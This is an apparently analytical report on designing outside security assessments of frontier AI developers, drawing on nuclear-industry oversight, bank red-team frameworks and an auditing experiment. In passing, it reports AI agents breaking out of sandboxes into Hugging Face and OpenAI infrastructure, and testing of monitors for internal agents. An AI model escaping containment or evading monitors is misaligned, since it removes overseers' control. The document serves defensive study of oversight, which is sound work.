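The reports had come from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the crews more professional. They told the company's managers first, and went to the NRC when nothing changed. INPO's evaluators had repeatedly criticised the weak supervision that let crews sleep, but Pate's chronology doesn't credit them with finding the sleeping. Crews presumably stay awake while evaluators are in the building. An assessor of an AI developer will have the same trouble detecting habits that people can suspend for two weeks, such as sharing passwords.

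INPO was most useful after the shutdown. The company thought the problem lay with one plant's operators, but Pate insisted that it began at head office. In September 1987 INPO gave the plant another 5 rating and showed the chief executive a table of problems that had recurred since 1984. At a meeting in October, the chief executive asked the INPO team, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised.

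Pate had already taken the matter to a committee of the company's board. In January 1988 he wrote to the committee's chairman that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin sent it to the NRC 18 days later. He thought the letter raised no new substantive issues, but wrote that top management accepted full responsibility. The company had hired 29 outsiders and was looking for another to lead its nuclear business. In the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, the chief executive told employees that the plan's main themes were plant leadership and station culture.

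This account comes mostly from INPO, but the company conceded the central point in its letter. INPO had identified the right problem more than two years before the shutdown. Its private warnings did not fix the problem, and the company changed course only after the regulator closed the plant. By the end, Pate wanted the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator to read his findings, which meant giving up much of the secrecy INPO normally defends.

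An agreement with an AI developer would need to settle in advance who hears about a serious finding that the developer ignores. Sharing findings more widely, though, makes them harder to keep confidential. Pate marked his letter "private and confidential", but anyone can now read it in the NRC's archive, where the copy is marked with the number of a freedom of information request.

### Davis-Besse: the damage that everyone missed

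On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten away the steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the lid normally had 165 millimetres of carbon steel at that point. Only a stainless steel lining about 6 millimetres thick remained. The lining held, so there was no accident.

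An NRC team found evidence of the corrosion from at least 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and faulted the owner, FirstEnergy, for not properly removing boric acid deposits from the lid. NRC inspectors also found that maintenance staff had missed the signs several times. The NRC was partly to blame too, because it had let the plant postpone a shutdown meant for checking for cracked tubes, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) points out. The NRC later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million.

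If INPO visited plants about as often then as it does now, at least one of its teams went to Davis-Besse while the lid was corroding. The reports are private, so an outsider can't easily check what that team wrote. After two similar cases in 1987, somebody should have been looking for this kind of damage. INPO was created to organise learning from such cases, but a task force concluded in *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience.

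A second inspector doesn't help much if both inspectors look in the same places. In the 1990s, after the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations with the regulator's, NRC staff replied that the two substantially agreed on Davis-Besse. This was years before the discovery, and both evaluations may have been accurate at the time. But agreement alone is weak evidence that a plant is sound.

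The likely lesson for AI developers is that assessors need to inspect systems directly, as well as watch people work and read their procedures. Those methods can reveal a poor safety culture, but interviews and drills alone would not have found the stray copy of model weights in the invented example.

Once the damage at Davis-Besse was known, INPO sent every plant recommendations, including one to discuss the case with managers, and its teams checked what each plant had done. In 2003 it started special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems. INPO could also press for improvements more freely than the regulator. An NRC official told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that his agency might have to weigh costs and benefits before requiring better leak detectors, while other officials thought INPO might push for them. By then somebody had leaked INPO's confidential report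 on Davis-Besse.

### Start-ups that have not joined

INPO's perfect membership record is with utilities, and in 2026 it was less successful with start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The supplier programme had eleven reactor vendors in all, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

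Some of the companies outside INPO were open to joining, and Oklo hoped to do so within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors, but that it would keep using INPO's best practices, which is a mild form of free-riding. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers had not seen INPO's benefits and were more likely to regard it as red tape. Many of them have not yet built a reactor, so their reluctance may fade when they need operators, training and insurance.

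The government is also reducing its oversight. The White House has told the NRC to move resources from oversight to licensing, and the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended a plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed in companies that INPO inspects. A start-up that stays out of INPO could end up with less scrutiny from both INPO and the NRC.

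The start-ups are a better guide than the utilities to how AI developers might behave, because they depend on investors, guard their designs and are in a hurry. Place told Gallier that INPO was negotiating confidentiality agreements because these companies understandably want to protect their intellectual property. The utilities that founded INPO had much less to hide from one another.

### Which of INPO's conditions hold for AI developers

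A small membership is the easiest condition for AI developers to meet. INPO works with 22 members, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, so their chief executives could all meet together. They could also afford a budget as large as INPO's. Split among five developers, it would come to $22 million a year each, which is little compared with the cost of frontier training. But INPO also borrows hundreds of specialists from its members, and with only five developers, every borrowed specialist would come from a direct rival of the one being assessed.

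The reputations of AI developers are only partly tied together. The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 set back nuclear power in the United States and helped end it in Germany. A theft of model weights might hurt the whole AI industry in the same way, especially if the thief then used the model in an attack. But after a smaller breach, competitors could gain the victim's customers. A theft can also stay secret for years, or may never come out, so executives have less reason to fear a scandal.

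Limited competition is the condition that AI developers fit worst. Utilities have traditionally sold power in separate territories, so a plant that shares a better way to maintain a pump does not lose customers to its neighbor. INPO reports that members kept sharing information after some of them began to compete, which is encouraging. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and their training methods are a large part of their commercial advantage. Limiting the visits to security would help, because a rival that learns to set an alarm on bulk reads of model weights can protect its own weights better but does not learn how to build a better model.

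Nuclear technology also changes slowly. A finding about a reactor vessel may matter for decades, so a visit every two years is often enough, though even this can fail, as it did at Davis-Besse. A frontier developer might replace its computing clusters and rewrite its access rules between two such visits, so INPO's continuous monitoring would suit a developer better. But a steady flow of data about a developer's defences would give intruders another place to look, and the outside body would have to guard that data as carefully as the developer guards its weights.

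AI developers in the United States also lack a regulator like the NRC. At Peach Bottom, years of private criticism achieved less than one NRC shutdown order. In 2010, after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. Frontier developers could still put pressure on one another, and customers or insurers might partly replace the threat of a shutdown, but nobody could close the data centre of a developer that ignored them all.

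### Safety inspections and security inspections

INPO's assessments also differ from security assessments because they mainly cover how well a plant operates. Its large visits cover subjects such as maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and fire safety, and the listed areas do not include protection against attackers. The leak of INPO's findings on Davis-Besse may have embarrassed FirstEnergy, but it did not weaken any reactor. A leaked list of an AI developer's security weaknesses, however, would help attackers get in. INPO's confidentiality rules have protected candour for decades, but that does not prove they would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

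The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a separate service for security, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). Only at a government's invitation, it sends experts from several countries to examine how the state protects nuclear material and facilities against theft and sabotage. The experts compare the state's laws and the protection at its sites with international guidance.

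In subject matter, IPPAS reviews are closer than INPO's to what an AI developer needs, and they show that states will let foreigners examine some of their most sensitive defences. But the host is a government, which can restrict the findings under its own secrecy laws and order a plant operator to act on them. A company that invites assessors has to rely on a contract to keep the findings secret, and it alone decides whether to fix the problems they identify.

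## How an on-site security assessment works, step by step

Nuclear inspectors mostly watch people work and compare a site with written guidance, while financial regulators have specialists attack banks' live systems. In CBEST, which British regulators have used since 2014, a bank hires accredited testers who imitate the attackers most likely to target it. The European Central Bank has a similar framework called TIBER-EU. Banks can volunteer for either, though regulators can also ask for a CBEST test or make a TIBER-EU test compulsory. In both, a public authority follows the work from start to finish. An AI developer that invites assessors may have no such authority watching, so its agreement with the assessors has to settle more in advance.

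These tests are slow. The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* allows about six weeks to set up, ten to study likely attackers, fourteen to test and four to close. That adds up to about 34 weeks, but the average project takes 9 to 12 months.

### Agreeing on scope and limits

Before anyone visits, the two sides agree in writing what the assessors will examine. In CBEST, the regulator names the services whose failure could do serious harm, and the bank proposes the systems behind each one. They then agree what the testers should try to achieve in each system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) calls these goals flags and requires at least one for each system. At an AI developer, a flag might be a harmless marked file stored beside the model weights, or an unapproved change to a line of training code. To test containment, the flag could be a web page that AI agents inside the sandbox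 should not be able to reach.

The wording of the agreement limits what assessors can find. In the invented example, an agreement covering only the guarded cluster would have excluded the forgotten copy of the weights, while one covering every copy, wherever it is, would have made searching for stray copies part of the assessment. The ECB achieves some of this broader coverage by letting testers use a bank's whole network to reach the systems in scope.

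A developer can also limit the scope to its best-defended systems, on purpose or out of habit. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose public service is well built but whose training systems and weight storage are much more exposed. An assessment of the public service alone could be accurate and still seriously mislead readers about the company's overall security. CBEST testers must tell the regulator if they suspect a bank of leaving out vulnerable systems or warning its defenders about the test. Assessors of an AI developer might have nobody to tell, but they could still list every exclusion in the report, with the developer's reason for it, and decline to draw conclusions about the company as a whole.

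The agreement also limits what the assessors may do. Under the ECB's contract terms, testers may not bribe or threaten staff, deliberately interrupt critical services or alter data in an uncontrolled way. They must protect information at least as strictly as the bank does, and the contract covers how they destroy data afterwards. A small control team inside the bank can stop the test at any moment. An AI developer would want the same power, because a crash in the middle of a large training run could be expensive. The developer could also forbid assessors from taking weights off the premises, since reading a small part of a file is enough to prove access.

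The assessors' own login accounts need limits too, because a forgotten account would itself be a security weakness. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts about outsiders who test models. It lists stolen login details and persistent access among the risks. It recommends two familiar computer security measures, which are giving each person the least access the task requires and making that access expire.

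A developer that trains models in a rented data centre can't give permission for tests on the landlord's equipment, and testers without permission may be breaking the law. The ECB recommends that banks write testing rights into their contracts with technology suppliers. A developer that waits until the assessors arrive to negotiate these rights will probably have to exclude the data centre from the tests, even though it may hold the model weights.

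### What to measure against

An assessor needs a benchmark to judge whether a control is too weak. RAND's benchmarks fit AI developers best, though RAND did not write them as a standard. General standards such as ISO 27001 cover passwords, access reviews and suppliers, which matter as much at an AI developer as at a bank, but their drafters did not have in mind a company whose own AI agents might break out of a test environment. Mitch and colleagues faced this gap when they designed their government mandate, which would draw on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, "if developed".

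Much of an assessment needs no standard. An assessor can report that no alarm went off when she read the weights, even if people disagree about what an adequate alarm is. She can also compare the developer's practice with its own promises and report, for example, that two hundred people can read the weights when the policy says only twelve can. Because this comparison favours developers that promise little, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also look at regulations and good practice elsewhere in the industry.

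The assessor can also describe a test precisely enough for readers to judge it. For example, the finding "Three testers with an ordinary employee's access reached the weights in nine days" is useful to an engineer even if no standard specifies how long it should have taken.

Without an agreed standard, though, the assessor can't say that the developer complies with anything, and two assessors could disagree about whether the same evidence shows sufficient protection. Developers would also be hard to compare, because each assessor would have set a different threshold. If she thinks the security is inadequate, she should say that this is her own judgement and specify the kind of attacker she has in mind.

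### Documents, interviews and access records

Most assessors start by requesting and reading the company's policies, network diagrams, past incident reports, earlier test results and a list of every place that holds model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting outsiders read sensitive material on the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued devices. This stage gives the assessors an overview of the company's defences and a set of claims to check.

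Document review can miss problems because the documents may be wrong. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes this point about reviews of how companies test their models. A review of the method can show that a test measures the wrong thing, but it can't catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test. Reviews of security documents have the same limit. For example, a policy may require an alarm on bulk reads of the model weights, but reading the policy won't reveal that the alarm is switched off on one system.

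Interviews help show how people work. An engineer might mention, without thinking it important, that everyone copies weights to the faster storage before a big experiment. Interviews fail when the company picks and prepares the people, or when a manager sits in. So the assessor should choose names herself from the list of accounts with access, and talk to people outside the security team. At the US federal agency that CISA tested in 2023, system administrators spent weeks looking into odd behaviour on the network without the agency's security centre knowing, so an assessor who interviewed only the security centre would not have heard about it.

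In CBEST, the bank first scores its own ability to gather intelligence about attackers and collects evidence for each score. An outside specialist then challenges the scores in a meeting, drawing on experience of similar firms. This saves the specialist time, but it means the assessment starts from the bank's own scores.

Next the assessor compares what people told her with physical and electronic records. In a data centre she checks who may enter the rooms that hold the weights, who did enter, and whether anybody noticed any differences between the two. On the network she compares accounts, including those that programs and AI agents use, with the current list of staff and contractors. In the invented example, the assessor found the second storage system during this step.

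But the records an assessor needs may already have been deleted. The agency that CISA tested kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days. The engineer in the example copied the weights eight months before the visit, so that agency would no longer have had a record of the copying, and the assessor would have had to spot the system from later traffic. Records can also be wrong. The agency's analysts trusted file dates that an intruder could have changed, so they misjudged when the breach had happened. An assessor should prefer records that the people under examination cannot alter.

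### Testing the defences

Technical testing shows whether the controls work. CBEST tests run on the bank's live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason against it. An AI developer has an extra reason to accept live testing, because a test copy of its network would contain only the systems it knows about and would miss any copy of the weights it had lost track of.

Testers first decide which attackers to imitate. In CBEST, one firm studies the likely attackers and writes scenarios, which the testers turn into a plan. They must always consider a malicious insider and an attack through a supplier. The foreword to the Bank of England's web guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, singles out these two scenarios as valuable because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge. Both scenarios also suit AI developers, as the Mythos and OpenAI incidents showed.

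If testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", the access they failed to gain, so that they can test the next barrier. Otherwise they could spend the whole visit on one strong outer barrier and leave everything behind it unexamined. Both frameworks require a record of each leg-up, and the report needs to include it, because testers reaching the weights is much less alarming if the control team let them past three barriers.

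A test that fails to reach the weights is weak evidence that they are safe. The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law. A state can also wait for a new software flaw or recruit an employee, and no contract will let an assessor do either. A test gives its firmest results when the developer's defenses fail, since one undetected read of the weights proves that the alarm didn't work.

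During the test, the assessors need frequent contact with the developer. In a covert test, they talk to the control team, because the defenders are not supposed to know about the test. The ECB requires meetings at least once a week and recommends daily ones at critical moments. In an open test, the assessors can meet the defenders every day. Daily contact prevents accidents and helps the company tell the test apart from a real intrusion. It also lets urgent repairs begin early if the company acts promptly. CISA's team promptly told its contacts at the agency it was testing that a server lacked an available security update, but the agency took more than two weeks to install it.

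Contact between assessors and defenders can also spoil a test. If the defenders learn where the assessors will look next, they can fix problems there and leave the rest alone. When a bank's staff detect the testers during a covert test, the ECB allows the control team to propose ways to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers and staff can finish the work openly.

### From the exit meeting to the return visit

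At the exit meeting, the assessors tell the developer's leaders what they found before finalizing anything. This lets the developer start repairs early and explain anything the assessors may have misread. The chief executive should attend, as at the nuclear plants, because some findings will require money or inconvenience other teams. Even a good meeting can achieve little, as happened at Peach Bottom.

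The draft report generally follows within two weeks of the end of testing in CBEST and within four weeks in TIBER-EU. AI developers could copy TIBER-EU's next step, in which the defenders write their own report comparing what they noticed and did with what the testers did, hour by hour if the records allow. The two teams then replay the attack together. This can show that an alarm went off but nobody read it, which needs a different fix from a missing alarm.

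Brundage and colleagues would give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards against pressure to change the conclusions. If the developer in the example shows that the stray file held an old model of little value, the assessor should lower the severity of that finding. The missing alarm should stay in the report, because no alarm would have sounded for the newest model either. Recording each change and the evidence for it would make it harder for a company to bargain away findings one at a time.

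Under TIBER-EU, the defenders' report, the replay and an open exercise must all be finished within ten weeks of the end of testing. Once the authority has checked the reports, the bank has up to eight more weeks to finish a summary and a remediation plan. It can therefore take more than four months after testing ends to get a complete set of repair dates. An AI developer could have replaced part of its network by then, so it should use the exit meeting to set repair dates for the worst findings.

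A TIBER-EU test ends with an attestation that the test followed the rules. Other authorities can accept the attestation instead of demanding a test of their own, but it does not certify that the bank is secure, or even that the bank has finished its repairs. A customer who saw a similar document from an AI developer could easily mistake it for proof that the developer is secure.

Assessors need to return and repeat the original test to confirm that the repairs worked, because a developer can close a ticket without fixing the problem. They should also look for the same problem elsewhere, since the developer may have deleted one stray copy without searching for others. The agency that CISA tested made some broader repairs, removing more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary and rebuilding some groups of servers from scratch. CBEST's regulators supervise repairs after the test, but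 a developer that volunteers for an assessment can decline to invite the assessors back. The original agreement should therefore require a return visit, before anyone knows how bad the findings are.

### A document audit, a purple team or a long campaign

A developer has to choose how much of the visit to spend on each kind of work. A document audit concentrates on policies and records. In a purple-team exercise, testers work openly with the defenders, trying an attack and then checking together what the defenders could see. In a long red-team campaign, testers work in secret for months.

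CISA's test of the federal agency is a well-documented example of the long campaign. It lasted about eight months in 2023, and the agency's defenders had no warning. For the first five months, a red team imitated hackers working for a state. After reaching its main objectives, the team also imitated less skilled attackers, hoping someone would notice. CISA then told the agency's security centre about the test, and the team spent three months working with the defenders.

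The team went undetected through the first phase despite many signs. The agency's security software had blocked several of the team's tools, but staff did not check its alerts every day. The administrators' investigation never reached the security centre. One afternoon, a fault in the team's software sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic across the network, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. For AI developers, the size of model weights is a protection only if somebody reacts to a large transfer.

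During the three months of joint work, the red team held weekly discussions with technical staff. It withheld the traces of its activity so that the agency had to learn to recognise suspicious behaviour in general. CISA reports that the defenders became measurably faster at responding to known techniques. It also found that they had grown used to the agency's internal red team. A new team with different habits got past nearly all their detection rules, which suggests that a developer should not rely on the same testers every year.

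One agency's results are weak evidence of how AI developers would do. CISA also had a legal right to test that agency with or without notice, but CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a voluntary test that an operator of critical infrastructure asked for.

| | Document audit | Purple-team exercise | Long red-team campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows about it | Everyone involved | Testers and defenders | A small control team |
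| Usual length | Weeks | Days or weeks | Months |
| Good at finding | Missing or contradictory rules | Blind spots in monitoring | Weaknesses that combine, and alarms that nobody reads |
| Likely to miss | Controls that exist only on paper | How defenders behave when nobody warns them | Anything off the testers' route |

An audit, a purple team and a red team could each miss the stray copy of the weights. An audit will miss it if it relies on the developer's inventory. A purple team will find it only if somebody suggests looking. A red team needs only one route to the weights, so if it finds an easier route than the stray copy, it may never come across the second storage system. The assessor in the example found the copy by comparing two records that should have agreed.

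A developer would probably learn most from a first visit that combines that kind of checking with a purple-team exercise. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* guidance on purple teaming (2025) lists things the open exercise can cover that the covert test could not, such as attacks the testers had no time to try. A long covert campaign may also leave weaknesses open for months because nobody has told the defenders about them, and real attackers can use them in the meantime. A covert campaign makes more sense later, once the developer believes its alarms work and wants to know whether anyone responds to them in the middle of the night.

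### How sure the assessors can be

Two assessments can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much evidence supports a conclusion. RAND's security levels rate how strong the protection is, whereas AALs rate how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an assessment with a high AAL can still find that the protection is very poor.

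| Level | Time | Access | What it can detect | Feasible, as of January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of one system from outside, and a little internal information | Glaring gaps and basic failures | Now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view inside key systems, internal documents, interviews across departments | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
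| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of outside testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests. But the auditor still assumes that the sampled parts are typical of the rest and that the company isn't lying, so the audit can miss a sophisticated fraud or a system that nobody mentioned.

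AAL-3 removes most of the need for that trust. The auditor watches major decisions as they happen and checks the company's use of computing power, which would reveal a large secret training run. AAL-4 is for readers who think the company would take any chance to cheat, and who therefore could not rely on AAL-3 in the most serious cases. It borrows from arms control treaty verification and would use special hardware and independent teams to guard against tampering with the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest it might one day be used to check an agreement between the United States and China.

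Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They call AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments starting soon, and they give their cost estimates with "very high uncertainty". Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, and may be inclined to see a need for more assessment.

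A security visit does not fit neatly into this scale because the scale also covers subjects as varied as the misuse of models and the way a company makes decisions. A visit with interviews, access records and attempts to break in would gather much of the direct evidence that AAL-2 calls for, though only on security, and perhaps in less time. Like AAL-2, it would rely on the company's honesty. That is reasonable when a developer has volunteered to find its own weak points, since hiding them would waste its money, but much less so when it joined to please a customer or head off a law.

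### If the visit is out of date in months

A sceptic could say that an assessment is worth little at a company that changes as fast as a frontier developer, because engineers add storage, new staff arrive, and within months the report describes a network that no longer exists. Rules for banks do not help here, because they allow long gaps between tests. Significant banks in the EU must undergo threat-led tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), although the ECB (2025) notes that it may change the frequency.

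The objection holds for individual security holes but is weaker for habits. In the example, the finding about the password is out of date once somebody changes it. The habits of copying weights for an experiment and forgetting the copies, and of leaving alerts unread, could last for years. Brundage and colleagues accept that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, but they put a company's general security among the slower-changing matters, which need a thorough assessment once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automatic monitoring would track settings that change all the time.

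Assessors would also attach conditions to each finding, so that the finding lapses when the conditions no longer hold. An assessor might write that her conclusion about the model weights holds as long as they stay on two named clusters. If the developer puts the weights on a third, everyone who relies on the report can tell which finding no longer applies. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if someone is required to report the change.

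Continuous assessment costs more than a single visit, but it may be worth the extra money. In the earlier worked example, a visit cut the yearly chance of theft by four percentage points, each worth $10 million to the developer. If that benefit fades evenly to nothing over the year as the systems change, the average reduction is two points, worth $20 million. Continuous assessment that kept the full four points would add another $20 million. If it cost $5 million a year more than the single visit, the developer would be $15 million better off.

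That gain disappears if the standing access adds one and a half points to the chance of theft, which could happen because an intruder could take over the outsiders' permanent accounts. Technology may eventually reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues mention trials in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected computing hardware to test models while each side kept its information from the other. The trials involved only small systems that were not in real use.

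Until something like that works at full scale, a developer can keep the monitoring on its own machines and let the assessors examine the results on site. For example, the developer can run a nightly search for copies of the weights, and the assessors can occasionally plant a test copy to see whether the search finds it.

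## Who does the assessing, and who pays

The assessor in the invented example could have come from a government agency, a commercial security firm, a nonprofit or a rival AI developer. Any of them might have found the stray copy of the weights, but they differ in which attackers they can imitate, how many visits they could make in a year, and what concerns a developer would have about them.

| | Government team | Commercial security firm | Nonprofit | Staff lent by rivals |
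|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main skill | Imitating hostile states | Breaking into company networks | Understanding AI models and agents | Running and defending systems like the host's |
| Secret intelligence | Some teams have it | Little, unless a government shares it | Little | Mostly what their employer has seen |
| Capacity | Small, with high demand | Largest | Very small | A few people, whom their own employer also needs |
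| Conflict of interest | The government may also be a customer and a regulator | The developer pays, and may buy or sell other things | Donors, personal ties, free access from developers | Their employer competes with the host |
| Developer's likely fear | Findings reach a regulator | The same firm works for a rival | Findings become public | Trade secrets and staff leave with the visitors |

### Government red teams

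Government teams are probably the best at imitating state hackers. Mitch and colleagues point out that some of these teams use classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian hackers work, so they can copy methods that a private tester may never have seen. Government teams have also tested isolated networks that hold state secrets, which resemble a well-protected store of model weights. They can stay for months, as CISA did at the federal agency in 2023. Private engagements typically last two or three months, judging by the testing firms' websites.

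Defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure can get these tests free, and Mitch and colleagues would extend the offer to AI developers. But government red teams struggle to hire and keep people, and the US military's demand for these teams is already high. In early 2025 the government's efficiency reviews also cut staff from CISA's red teams. CISA's eight-month campaign therefore shows what a government team can do, but it isn't good evidence of how many AI developers such a team could visit.

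Developers may not want government testers. Mitch and colleagues expect them to worry about intellectual property, their duty to protect customers' data, disruption, and weaknesses that invite more government scrutiny. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that by October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. A developer's lawyers would want to know whether one federal agency could pass its findings to another. Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest, because they may prefer to keep a software flaw secret for their own use.

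A developer might get some of the benefit without letting the agency in. Mitch and colleagues suggest that governments grant security clearances to selected staff at developers, or give developers "tearlines", which are declassified summaries that leave out the secret sources. Private testers could use the same summaries to decide what to imitate in their attacks, though they would still lack the agency's tools and experience.

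### Firms, nonprofits and rivals

A commercial firm is the easiest assessor to hire. Mitch and colleagues found signs that Anthropic and OpenAI already bring in outside testers occasionally. A firm has an incentive to understate problems if it wants next year's contract and to exaggerate them if it also sells repairs, and there is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

The nonprofits that work with AI developers mostly study models, although some of their work comes close to security. The best known is METR, based in California. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These tests are directly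 relevant to whether a developer can contain its own agents.

METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in had a narrower purpose than a security assessment. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their review, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They wanted to understand the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. The review excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure and the way OpenAI investigated the incident. A security assessor would probably have started with those two.

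Engineers from a rival developer would know the most about storing weights and containing agents, but they would also be the hardest to let in. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from the METR team working in its offices because evaluators may also work for other companies, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains. It would be unlikely to show more to an engineer employed by OpenAI. Rivals' staff could still help write attack scenarios off-site. Former employees are another possibility, though Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

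For a first visit, a commercial firm with a few AI specialists from a nonprofit looks like the most practical choice. Brundage and colleagues also favour consortia and subcontracting where no single organisation has all the expertise. Government intelligence could guide the team's choice of attacks. But the developer should limit how many people it admits, because every additional organisation is another place information can leak from.

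### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The most useful evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit yearly audits to the state regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The study covered all 473 plants eligible for private audits in two industrial regions.

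The old system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing one properly cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

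The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.

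In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The gap between reported and actual violations was especially large for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did.

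Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms also reported false passes less often under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the plants also polluted less than those under the old rules. The average difference was 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

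The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe from the plant if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business without random assignment. The researchers do have some non-experimental evidence, though, that paying for accuracy helped on its own.

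### What carries over to AI developers

The same audit firms behaved differently when someone other than the company being audited chose and paid them. That is a good reason to change how AI developers hire assessors rather than rely on finding unusually honest ones. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and several features of the Gujarat setting would be hard to copy.

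A company's incentive to choose a lenient assessor depends on who will read the result. Plants in Gujarat wanted clean audits because the regulator would see them. A developer has the same reason to look for a lenient assessor only when a customer or government asks for an attestation. Independent payment of assessors therefore matters more for the attestation, the short statement that outsiders rely on, than for the full report.

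Back-checking is also easier with pollution, since two competent teams should get similar readings. Two red teams may take different routes into a network and report different weaknesses without either making a mistake. A second team could still check findings that should match, such as whether an alarm sounds when someone reads a large amount of weight data.

If five developers each had one visit a year, back-checking 20% of the visits would mean one check a year, too few to identify a careless assessor. Back-checking 20% of the findings from every visit would produce more evidence, but every developer would have to let in a second group of outsiders.

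Random assignment needs a pool of assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations could competently test a frontier developer. The developer would also object to a firm with close ties to a competitor. Choosing at random among three or four acceptable firms would preserve some of the benefit. But a developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it were assigned a strict firm, while a Gujarat plant that filed no audit risked closure and losing its water and electricity.

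### Anthropic pays Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic picked Accenture, a large consulting company, as an evaluator and agreed to pay it directly, the arrangement the Gujarat experiment replaced. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said the urgency of the work justified paying directly, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would be closer to what the researchers set up in Gujarat.

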